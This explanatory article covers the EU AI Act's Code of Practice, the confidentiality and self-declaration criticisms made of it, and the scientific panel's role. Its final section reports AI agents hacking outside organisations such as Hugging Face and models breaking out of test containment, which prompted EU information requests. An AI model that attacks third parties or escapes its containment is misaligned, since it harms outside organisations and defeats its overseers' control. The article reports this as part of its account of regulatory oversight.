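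Google signed the Code, but Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that the Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. He cited departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. Copyright was not Samwald's area, but the other two concerns are relevant to the Safety and Security Chapter because companies must give the AI Office detailed information about a model before its release. The Act requires the Office to keep this information confidential, but that does not reduce the delay. Samwald, by contrast, hoped that clear rules would help European AI advance faster, though neither side gave figures.

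Twenty-six companies initially signed at least part of the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter.

Peukert raised a different problem, that it is unclear who is accountable for the Code. The chairs wrote it, companies decided whether to sign, and the AI Office and the AI Board assessed it. Nobody controlled all three steps, and there was no formal vote. Because signature and approval took only three weeks, he suspects the final text already reflected all the main parties' limits. He also thinks their broad support gives the Code fairly solid legitimacy.

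The confidentiality declaration makes the problem worse. If a company persuaded the chairs to weaken a rule, the public can see the change by comparing drafts, but the chairs can't explain why they made it. There may be good reasons to let drafters talk freely while they work, but five more years of silence after publication is harder to justify for rules this important.

Other critics think the system relies too much on trust in companies. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories support the Code and want the EU to enforce it fully. But they point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and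 test results. This reliance on self-declaration is probably the most serious weakness of the chapter's procedure, and more staff at the AI Office would only partly solve it.

### The scientific panel

Members of the scientific panel, which Samwald joined in June 2026, serve for two years and can be reappointed. They advise the AI Office and national authorities on systemic risks, how to test general-purpose models, and which models should count as posing a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

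The panel's strongest instrument is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). An alert needs a simple majority of the members and can lead the Commission to demand documents, test the model itself or require changes. The panel can't fine a company or ban a model. If a third of the members support it, the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a company, but the AI Office may refuse.

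Members must publish their interests and may not take instructions from anyone. Samwald now advises on enforcing a law whose Code he helped write. His knowledge of the text is useful for this, though he may be less impartial than others about whether the chapter works.

The panel soon had a real case when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations in 2026, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI's agents attacked. The EU began to look into the incidents, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Both companies have signed the Safety and Security Chapter, which commits them to assess risks during development as well as after release. But a voluntary code can't extend the law, so it doesn't settle whether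 the Act covers these models.

After a special meeting on 9 October, the panel contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent the two companies. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had broken containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* gives these details but does not name the members who proposed the questions.

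The panel's members first met in person at that second meeting, on 23 November, where they discussed the scope of their first work on model evaluations and on all four risks that the Code singles out. As of early December 2026, the panel does not appear to have published an opinion or a qualified alert, and Samwald's June statement seems to be his latest public comment on the AI Act.
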